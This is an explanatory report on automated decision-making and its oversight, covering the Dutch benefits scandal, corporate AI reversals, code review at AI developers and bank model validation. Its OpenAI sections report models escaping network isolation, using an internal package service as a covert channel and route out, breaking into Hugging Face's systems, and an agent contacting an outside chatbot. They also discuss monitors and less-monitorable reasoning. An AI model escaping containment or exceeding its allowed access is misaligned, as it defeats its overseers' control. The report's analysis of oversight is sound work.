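Some of the worst treatment began with a fraud team called CAF, which the tax authority set up in 2013 to pursue intermediaries who organized fraud. When the team suspected a childcare organization, the benefits department could stop payments to all the parents who used it before reviewing their cases individually. In the case known as CAF 11, the department stopped payments in 2014 to 232 families who used the same childminder center, although investigators had found no evidence of fraud there.

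Top officials discussed a working assumption that 80 percent of the parents in such groups were in the wrong and 20 percent were not. The House of Representatives inquiry found no figures to support this. The untested assumption concerned the accuracy of investigators' suspicions rather than of the model. Officials who accepted it hardly believed those suspicions were near-perfect, because it meant that one family in five was innocent. The officials noted in 2015 that politicians should discuss this "dilemma", but the item later disappeared from their action list.

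The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that these investigations had not used the model. Four months later it corrected itself, saying that a screening team that helped decide whether to start a CAF investigation had received the model's scores. The model was therefore more important than it first seemed, but the correction doesn't show how many investigations the scores influenced.

### Who saw the problem

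In 2013 the deputy national ombudsman questioned the citizenship indicator. After hearing the department's explanation, the deputy concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. The department could have tested this by comparing the people it selected with everyone who received the allowance, as the ministry did nine years later.

By 2014 officials at the tax authority wanted to soften the all-or-nothing rule. They proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, and Eric Wiebes, the state secretary for finance, supported them. But the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment was responsible for childcare policy. Its officials rejected a change in the law in January 2015 and, according to their minister, Lodewijk Asscher, never showed him the proposal. Wiebes had agreed to call Asscher if this happened, but his own officials didn't tell him it had.

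In late 2016, managers asked Sandra Palmen, the department's new technical coordinator, to examine CAF 11. She sent them a memo on 13 March 2017, five days after the Council of State ruled that the department had broken the rules on suspending payments. Palmen wrote that the department had acted reprehensibly and should offer some form of compensation. She also asked how managers could have stopped payments to 300 people on invalid grounds and ignored objections for two years.

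Palmen could only advise the managers she was criticizing. They discussed the memo the next day as a procedural matter, kept asking parents for documents, and did not tell the state secretary about her advice. DutchNews' *Renske Leijten*, an interview with a Socialist member of parliament, reports that Palmen moved to another department and her team was quietly disbanded. Parliament received the memo in October 2020 without its most important passages, and got the full text only after someone read those passages aloud at a public hearing.

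The National Ombudsman could investigate from outside and publish the results. The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, had asked for an investigation earlier, but the office twice referred her back to the tax authority's complaints department. The Ombudsman's August 2017 report criticized the treatment of the 232 families and recommended apologies and compensation, but the office could not order either. Officials told ministers that they had abandoned group stops in 2016, so Wiebes and his successor, Menno Snel, treated CAF 11 as an isolated case. In September 2017 Wiebes told parliament that there was no evidence of unnecessary harm, an answer he later called idiotic.

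Judges could overturn decisions, and parents brought them individual cases for years. The Council of State protected some families against the abrupt stops in CAF 11, but it upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 23 October 2019. It then changed its interpretation without waiting for parliament to change the law. Experts disagree about whether the department could have persuaded it to do so sooner. Marseille thought judges would have accepted a milder policy if the department had adopted one early on. Professor Zijlstra, who studied the rulings for the inquiry, thought an earlier change was possible but unlikely.

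González Pérez took the case to Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat member of parliament. Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking questions, and *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws brought the affair to wide attention in 2018. They could compare what parents told them with what ministers told parliament and embarrass a minister who gave a wrong answer, though none of them could order a repayment. After questions from the two news organizations, Snel learned in June 2019 that the case against the CAF 11 parents was too weak and decided that they should get compensation. He still let forced debt collection continue in other CAF cases until parliament insisted that November on stopping it.

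The data protection authority, which could examine the tax authority's records and fine it, ruled in July 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in May 2018 the tax authority still held second nationalities for over 1.4 million people, data it should have removed in 2014, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). By the time of the ruling, the department had already stopped running the model because it needed the caseworkers to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints, not because anyone had judged the model unsafe. Managers shut it down for good in July 2020 because it did not meet data protection requirements.

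### Whether belief in the model caused the harm

Even a perfect model would not have protected most of these parents. If it had selected only applications with real errors, the family that underpaid by €100 would still have been selected and owed €10,000. Under a proportionate repayment rule, a bad model would mainly have caused delays and paperwork. It would still have discriminated, because non-Dutch applicants would have faced more of both.

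The timing also suggests that the model was not the main cause. The department adopted the all-or-nothing rule four years before it started using the model, and group stops could begin with a tip about a childminder. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the best-known criticism of the model, describes it as one small but important part of the scandal. Still, the model helped determine who faced the rule, and it selected vulnerable people disproportionately often.

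The 2020 inquiry blamed the administration, lawmakers and the courts, but it should carry limited weight on this question because parliament left risk profiles and blacklists out of its remit. The House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024) did cover them, and found that the use of data to fight fraud had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment. Its main conclusion was still much the same as the 2020 inquiry's, that all three branches of government had failed. It added that members of parliament and journalists had pushed for tough fraud policy, so both groups had helped create the problem before they forced a correction.

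The department's funding arrangement was another cause. In 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, and until 2019 it had to recover that amount every year by reducing incorrect payments. If a typical error brought in €10,000 under the all-or-nothing rule, 2,500 cases would cover the cost, compared with 25,000 cases at proportionate repayments of €1,000. Amnesty argues that the target encouraged officials to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

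Some employees probably trusted the model too much. The department used it for more than six years without properly examining its results, and employees may have thought its mistakes were harmless because they knew a caseworker would look at every selected file. Officials also had reason to trust the all-or-nothing rule, because the country's highest administrative court kept approving it. But the evidence points more to a harsh rule, a financial target and a presumption of fraud than to overconfidence in the model's accuracy.

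### Compensation and a new set of errors

Snel resigned in December 2019, and the whole cabinet followed in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the finance ministry €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data. DutchNews' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports a second fine in April 2022, over FSV. An internal investigation had found instructions for staff to use people's nationality and appearance to judge fraud risk, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

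The government first expected several thousand victims, but by late 2020 the count had reached about 26,000 families. Eventually more than 68,000 people came forward and 44,000 received compensation, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 of those 44,000 were not victims. The government had recognized them as victims because the tax authority had supposedly stopped their allowance without sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. The tax authority's records showed that many had received one, and government auditors confirmed earlier in 2026 that the records were accurate. According to *NRC*'s seven sources, successive state secretaries knew about the records but kept staff from using them, partly because they feared being accused of treating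 parents unfairly again.

These parents received €30,000 or more each, so the payments came to at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the ministry will not reclaim the money. The mistakes also delayed help for real victims.

The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings. It said that people widely assumed at the start that the records were incomplete, so it had chosen to believe parents who said they had received no letter. After years of officials disbelieving honest parents, there was a good case for accepting some wrong payments, but that doesn't explain why the ministry didn't test its assumption about the records. The ministry also said it could not determine how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file, but a random sample would have given a good estimate.

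Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of the recovery operation. In September 2026 she had to intervene again because the operation was at risk of delay, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The state's liability may also grow. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government on 3 December about a court ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent.

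### The reforms so far

On 25 December 2019 the government ended the all-or-nothing rule by introducing proportionate payments. This was probably the most important reform, and also the simplest. A family that underpaid by €100 no longer has to repay the whole year's allowance, whatever system selects its file.

Changes to the oversight of algorithms are harder to assess. After the scandal, the ministry promised to test any replacement for the model against legal and human rights requirements before using it. Amnesty called for a public register of government algorithms in 2021, and the government opened one in December 2022. The register addresses a real gap. According to Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications service, the ministry admitted in 2022 that it had failed to mention a second predictive model when parliament asked what the benefits department was using.

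A journalist can learn from a register that a model exists and what data it uses. A register would have made the citizenship indicator easier to find, but it would not have shown what happened to parents after selection unless the department also published those outcomes. Few parents are likely to consult one. According to NL Times, the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism has warned that people often don't know the government is profiling them, and that these systems are becoming harder to monitor as agencies use more of them.

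In November 2024 the data protection authority found that DUO, the agency that pays student grants, had also used a discriminatory algorithm to look for abuse, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. The finding shows that the problem extended beyond the tax authority, but it is weak evidence about the reforms because it concerned DUO's past checks. The 2024 parliamentary committee warned that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow" and recommended giving the data protection authority a larger budget and moving the Council of State's judges into the ordinary judiciary. The reforms could be tested better if each agency published how many people its models select, how many of them turn out to have done nothing wrong, and how much money it wrongly takes from them.

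## What happened at companies that relied on AI and then reconsidered

The Dutch benefits department used its risk model for more than six years without properly examining the results. Commonwealth Bank of Australia took about four weeks to reverse job cuts it had justified by citing the success of a voice bot. Companies can find some mistakes faster than governments do because customer calls and checkout failures are hard to overlook.

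### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

The bank installed the bot to sort incoming calls, and in late July 2025 it announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Cootamundra Herald, an Australian newspaper, puts the total cuts at 90 jobs, including these 45. The 45 people answered customers' calls and did not review the bot's decisions, so the case tests the bank's claim about the bot more than the bank's oversight of it.

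Staff said the claim was false. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, an announcement to members, calls were rising, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal because, it says, the bank kept refusing to share its call figures. The bank backed down on 21 August after a review, which lasted three weeks according to Crozier (2025) in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*.

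The bank told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It apologized and let the 45 people keep their jobs, move to other roles at the bank or leave with a payout.

That statement leaves unclear whether the bot had failed. If a bot handled 2,000 calls a week but customers made 3,000 more calls than before, staff would be busier even though the bot worked as described. This fits the union's report that managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that a rise in calls would continue for months. HR Leader, a trade publication, attributes the 2,000 figure to the *Australian Financial Review* and reports a more damaging admission, that the reduction hadn't happened.

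Even if the figure was right, it seems too small to justify the cuts:

2,000 calls ÷ 45 people ≈ 44 calls a week each, or about nine a day

That allows 50 minutes per call in a 7.5-hour day. If one employee can handle 40 calls a day, ten people can handle 2,000 calls a week. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, but the bot's reported success could hardly justify that number by itself.

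Julia Angrisano, the union's national secretary, called the cuts "a cynical cost-cutting exercise". The saving was small, since the 45 jobs were about 0.1 percent of the bank's workforce in Australia, which Commonwealth Bank (2025) reported as the equivalent of more than 37,000 full-time employees. The cuts may have been a first step toward larger ones, or managers may have believed a promising early number. Either way, the bank could have kept paying the 45 salaries for a few months to see whether total calls fell.

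### Amazon's outages

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early 2026. During one, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account information for six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon and the journalists who covered the outages disagree about how much AI contributed to them.

In June 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to staff that efficiency gains from AI would let the company manage with fewer employees. Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January 2026. Jassy later attributed the October cuts to culture, saying Amazon had grown too fast during the pandemic. No public evidence shows how many of those laid off had reviewed code.

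The *Financial Times* and CNBC obtained internal documents about the outages. The table compares what they and other outlets reported with Amazon's position.

| Question | Reported by journalists | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI play a part? | A briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors | AI tools played a part in only one of the incidents, and AI-written code in none |
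| Did Amazon add a review layer? | Junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | It introduced no such requirement |
| Did job cuts contribute? | Engineers said that cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents | The cuts were not responsible |

Both sides agree that in one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says in a public statement that the cause was nonetheless "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one person's error spread further than it should have.

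This defense is narrow because it relies heavily on the phrase "AI-written code", as Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, points out. An engineer who asks an AI what to change and then types the change by hand has written the code, but most people would call the change AI-assisted. The briefing and Amazon's statement could therefore both be accurate about this incident, but they still conflict over whether AI contributed to a wider pattern.

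Amazon has a good point about the spread of the error, though. Limiting how much of the website one change can affect works equally well against bad AI advice and an engineer's typo, and it doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing the mistake.

The briefing changed before the meeting. According to Roytburg, the *Financial Times* saw two versions, and the reference to AI-assisted changes was missing from the later one. Whoever removed it may have been correcting an error or avoiding embarrassment, but either way the people at the meeting had one less reason to ask about AI.

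Sources conflict on whether Amazon requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted code changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* explains that Amazon had always reviewed code, but a separate approval for AI-assisted changes would be new. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents the additional senior reviews as fact. But *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes Amazon's denial that junior and mid-level engineers need this approval. Amazon has confirmed only that it fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance.

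CNBC's report may explain part of the disagreement. It said that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president for the retail website's technology, planned to add "controlled friction" to changes to the most critical parts of the site. Friction could mean an automated test or a delay as well as a senior engineer's approval. This approach would also take less work than reviewing every AI-assisted change, while still covering areas such as the checkout, where an error costs far more than on a help page.

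The evidence that layoffs caused the outages is weak. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* cites the newspaper's earlier interviews with several engineers, who blamed job cuts for a daily increase in incidents that needed a rapid response. They were close to the work, but they also had reason to dislike the cuts. To settle the question, Amazon would have to compare incidents per change in teams that lost many people with those in teams that lost few.

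### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made larger claims for its AI than Commonwealth Bank did. *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that Klarna's chatbot did the work of 800 customer service agents and resolved cases nine minutes faster than people. Klarna stopped hiring in late 2023 and let its workforce shrink from 4,500 to 3,500 as people left. It also said AI was saving it $10 million a year in marketing, legal and communications work.

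Neither customer service figure measures accuracy. The nine-minute difference may also exaggerate the gain in speed if the chatbot gets the easier cases. Suppose 80 percent of cases were easy and took people five minutes each, while the rest took 35 minutes, for an average of 11. A chatbot that handled only the easy cases, in two minutes each, would beat that average by nine minutes but would be only three minutes faster than people on the same cases.

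Klarna began recruiting people again in 2025 so that customers could always reach a person. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May of that year that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered as a result. Information Age reports that Klarna rehired some of its customer service staff.

In the Polish article *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, Chum (2026) draws the lesson that complicated cases need experts. The headline's claim that Klarna laid off 700 workers is doubtful because it conflicts with Burleigh's account of a hiring freeze and voluntary departures. Klarna had originally compared its chatbot to 700 agents, and that figure may have been mistaken for the number of layoffs.

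Klarna's reversal has more to do with oversight than Commonwealth Bank's, though both involved customer service. Suppose a chatbot wrongly refuses to cancel a late fee. If the customer can ask for a person, an agent can review the decision by looking at the account, and cancel the fee. If the company removes that option, the customer has to prove the error some other way or pay. The company can restore the option without having an agent read every conversation.

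Siemiatkowski's explanation also suggests that overconfidence was only part of the problem. A leader who puts too much weight on cost may know that quality will fall but underestimate how much customers will mind.

Klarna's 2025 change was a partial reversal. The company brought back some people but kept automating, and it has since given AI more to do. On 17 November 2026 it announced a personal assistant for WhatsApp and iMessage that can find and buy products, according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026). EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026) reports that only a small group of early users had access at first. Starting small is sensible, because an assistant that buys the wrong thing can cost a customer more than one that gives a wrong answer.

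### Who checks the code at AI developers

AI developers know their models better than their customers do, and those models now write most of the developers' code. The companies' published accounts of human review of that code are hard to compare because each describes a different kind of human involvement.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. AI was automating some components of the research, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports the underlying figure, that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

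The figure measures how much the AI can do without help, not how often somebody checks its work. An engineer who tells an AI to speed up a search function has steered the change, even without reading the result, so people didn't necessarily review all of the 88 percent. An AI might also make a change in the other 12 percent entirely by itself and still need a person's approval before it takes effect.

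The percentage of changes that involve people can also stay stable while each change gets less attention. Suppose a team used to make 100 changes a week, all with human involvement. With AI it makes 300, and people are involved in 88 percent of them, or 264. If the team spends the same total time on changes as before, each of the 264 gets about 38 percent of the time a change used to get.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave AI more credit. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu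 also stressed that humans would keep oversight of the process.

The two accounts can both be true, since AI might substantially improve parts of the work while people remain the bottleneck for the whole. But if releases keep getting faster, a promise to keep people involved will mean little unless those people have time to investigate and can delay a release.

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). They used the company's model, Claude, in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half thought they could fully delegate at most 20 percent of their work to it. Some worried about losing the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

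The survey dates from August 2025, and Anthropic's engineers may well delegate more to today's much stronger models. The survey also relied on the engineers' own estimates. Someone who says a task needs supervision may supervise it carefully or only glance at the result, and it is hard to distinguish the two from survey answers.

OpenAI relies more on automated checks of its staff's AI use. Employees who use Codex, its coding agent, must by default use Auto-Review, which looks for potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI also monitors all internal use in which its models can operate tools.

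Auto-Review is a form of review by exception, and it could work better than asking a person to approve every action. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a day and five of them are harmful. A user who has to approve all 500 might get tired and catch only one of the five. If Auto-Review sends the user ten actions, including four of the harmful ones, they have time to examine each and could stop all four. The fifth goes through without anyone seeing it. The design therefore depends on Auto-Review's ability to recognize harmful actions, and users have little chance to notice if that ability gets worse.

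### OpenAI's reviews before release

OpenAI also changed how it checks the models themselves after one of its safeguards failed. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, the models had used an internal software package storage service as a message board and a route to the internet. That service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident the next day.

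OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes the system the company now uses, which divides a model's life into three stages. In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation. In internal deployment, staff use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. In external deployment, the public can use it. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

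OpenAI requires different evidence at each review because the risks change. Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests whether the model acts as its developers intend and whether monitoring systems can track what it is doing. In one test, OpenAI replays records of real work in Codex to see how the model tends to behave. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety evaluations and goes back over the alerts that monitors raised during staff use. Outside organizations also test its most capable models.

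Utah's acne prescription pilot also works in stages, but the state has to approve Nolla's progress, while OpenAI approves its own. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that this framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. An overconfident leader could therefore still overrule the advisory group, subject to the committee's oversight.

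The reviews also examine a model at particular moments, so OpenAI needs other checks in between. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

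The monitoring was much faster than the decision to act on it. OpenAI now has a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but this doesn't shorten the time people take to decide to give the order. An automatic halt avoids that delay, and OpenAI now uses one when it detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

In September, OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model through rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a complete, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls that standard "aspirational" and acknowledges that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for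 AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Outsiders could judge the release reviews better if they knew how often a review had delayed a model or sent it back. If every model is approved, the teams might have prepared extremely well, or the review might be a formality.

### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

These cases show how relying on AI can go wrong, but not how often it does. Journalists cover outages and embarrassing reversals, but they have little reason to write about a company that cut its review of routine invoices and had no trouble.

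Suppose 1,000 companies reduce review and 50 of them regret it. If journalists report 40 percent of the failures and 0.5 percent of the successes, they will cover 20 failures and about five successes, so about 80 percent of the stories will be about failure. If 200 companies regret it instead, the true failure rate quadruples from 5 to 20 percent, but the share of stories about failure rises only to about 95 percent.

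Some leaders publicly report success. Roytburg writes that Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said he needed fewer people after the company cut 4,000 support jobs. Jack Dorsey's payments company, Block, also cut 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce, and linked the decision to productivity gains from AI. Dorsey predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. These statements come from the people who made the cuts, and they concern staffing rather than accuracy or review.

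The best reported example of lighter checking that worked is the hospital system Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, where radiologists read many more scans a month with no change in patient mortality. The hospitals already recorded what happened to patients afterwards, an advantage many companies lack.

News coverage misses both hidden failures and quiet successes, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower than the stories suggest. Commonwealth Bank's staff knew that calls were rising because they were answering them, and their union could challenge the bank's figures. But when a chatbot wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may give up, and the company may record the case as resolved.

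## Checks inside the organization: which ones kept working

Companies rarely find hidden errors like that one unless they pay somebody to look for them. Lawyers, compliance staff, model validators, auditors and directors all have some duty to look for errors, and any other employee can object. But most of these people work for the leaders whose decisions they may have to question. A check is independent if its budget, staff, information and right to act do not depend on those leaders. No check inside an organization is fully independent, though some come much closer than others.

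### Lawyers and compliance staff

Lawyers can stop a bad plan before it harms anyone, but the executives who want the plan usually decide what to ask and who reads the answer. If a director asks only whether the agency may use tax data to look for overpayments, the lawyers will probably say yes, even if they might have objected to demanding money on the basis of an annual average. Leaders can also ignore the answer, as Australian officials did with the 2014 warning about Robodebt and Dutch managers did with Sandra Palmen's memo.

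Compliance teams keep checking after a launch, so leaders who want less checking have to shrink the team or change its job. Meta's privacy reviewers had unusually strong protection against both. Radical Compliance notes that Meta's $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 requires independent audits every other year until 2039. The settlement also created an independent privacy committee on Meta's board, and only that committee can remove the officers who run the privacy program.

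Meta still cut risk staff in 2025, apparently from the teams responsible for complying with the settlement. Michel Protti, who moved into the top product privacy job as part of that settlement, announced the cuts. The arrangement protects a privacy officer from a chief executive who wants less review, but it doesn't help if the officer also believes automation does the work better. The outside auditors could still find the remaining review too thin.

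### How banks check their models

Banks probably have the most developed internal system for checking automated decisions. They use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose, and a bad model can cost them billions. In 2011 US regulators published guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing this risk. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the two other main federal bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

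A bank starts by listing the models it is using or developing, then ranks them by how much depends on each one. It may only need to keep a record of and monitor a model that chooses which customers get a brochure, but a model that approves mortgages needs much closer examination.

Validators examine important models, normally before the bank first uses them. They start with conceptual soundness, meaning whether a model's design, assumptions and data suit the job. At this stage, a validator could have exposed Robodebt's averaging error by testing the method on one invented payslip.

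Validators also compare the model's output with what later happened, which the regulators call outcomes analysis. The bank sets limits on acceptable performance and may need to adjust or replace a model that repeatedly falls outside them. Monitoring continues after approval because customers, products and markets change.

Suppose the benefits agency adopted this practice. Its validators expect the program to be wrong in 0.5 percent of cases, so they recheck 1,000 random cases each quarter and agree to investigate if they find ten or more errors. If the program is as accurate as they expect, they will find that many in only about 3 percent of quarters. If the error rate has risen to 2 percent, they will find that many in more than 99 percent of quarters. Choosing the limit in advance makes it harder for a director who sees 14 errors to decide that 14 is normal.

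The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", in which experts critically examine a model and get it changed where necessary. They need the expertise to find faults, the independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Palmen had the expertise to challenge the Dutch benefits department but not the standing. Internal auditors generally check whether the bank's model risk management is rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, rather than repeating the validators' work.

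The 2011 guidance was firmer about independence and said validation should generally be done by people who had no part in building or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. The 2026 version calls for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and gives the rigor of a review more weight than the bank's organizational structure. This is defensible, since a separate department can still do careless work, but it also makes it easier for an executive to argue that a validator on the developers' own team is independent enough. The regulators do warn about conflicts of interest between development and validation groups.

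### What the 2026 guidance leaves out

The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other kinds of AI. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The Dutch risk model would count as a model, but Robodebt's averaging probably would not. A bank could leave a calculation like Robodebt's off its inventory even if it affected hundreds of thousands of customers.

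The guidance is also not enforceable. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices resulting from poor model risk management. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, announced a plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

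Commentators in American Banker disagree about what the exclusion means. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that it leaves banks to work out the risks of AI agents by themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* replies that regulators may have left these systems out because they change too fast for any fixed framework. The guidance gives the second view some support, since it tells banks to rely on their own risk management for tools it doesn't cover. Still, a bank executive who is certain that an AI agent is accurate has no specific federal model guidance to satisfy before using it.

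### Whether model validation works

Evidence on which internal checks kept working is limited, and in the best-known case the check failed. In January 2012, nine months after the 2011 guidance came out, an investment office at JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model for estimating how much its portfolio could lose on a bad day. The bank's model reviewers approved it and the office's reported risk fell by about half, but the office went on to lose more than $6 billion.

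The bank's task force reported in 2013 that a spreadsheet behind the model had divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the correct change was 2 ÷ 5, or 40 percent, but the spreadsheet gave 2 ÷ 10, or 20 percent. The error made markets look about half as volatile as they were. The task force also found some evidence that the reviewers, who were formally independent, had hurried under pressure from the investment office they were checking. The office was over its risk limit and wanted the new model.

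The public seldom hears about bad models that validators stopped, so this case can't show that validation is useless. The regulators cite fifteen years of supervisory experience but give no figures on how often validation prevented a loss.

Outcome testing also catches wrongful approvals better than wrongful refusals. A bank that approves 800 of 1,000 loan applications eventually learns how many of the 800 borrowers default, but not how many of the 200 rejected applicants would have repaid, so a model can reject far too many good applicants and still pass. A benefits agency has the same problem and has to reopen a sample of refused claims to find the honest claimants.

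### Employees who object

Employees often notice a fault before any formal check detects it, but they may not mention it. Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85 percent recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. The sample was small and the study predates current AI, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often people stay silent about an AI system's errors.

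Two OpenAI employees emailed warnings to top executives before the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to a *New York Times* report whose opening Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no safeguards.

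*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several later signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. In October, the company said that its new monitors raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead when it ran them on a replay of the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). That supports the employees' concern, although OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight by then.

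The objection also went to people with other priorities. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, cites employees who said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions. A president has to weigh a request for slower testing against the company's other goals, including releasing on schedule.

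### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to examine it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Wang as a program manager on the safety team.

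The inquiry reportedly began after *The Information* published an article in September about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to make its reasoning less visible to people. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security team reportedly asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and found that some chats used disappearing messages.

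OpenAI said the three safety researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations.

The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they were the source for *The Information*, and argue that the article undermined their own efforts to limit designs that people can't monitor. They also dispute the reasons they heard for each dismissal:

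- Korbak was told orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job, and the letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way.
- Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that he coordinated with board members and top executives.
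- Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had permission for recruiting work and asked for the access to end, but the IT department failed to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its model designs, and disappearing messages make it hard to establish what someone shared. But if the company was still writing its rules for working with METR, a careful researcher could have broken one without knowing it.

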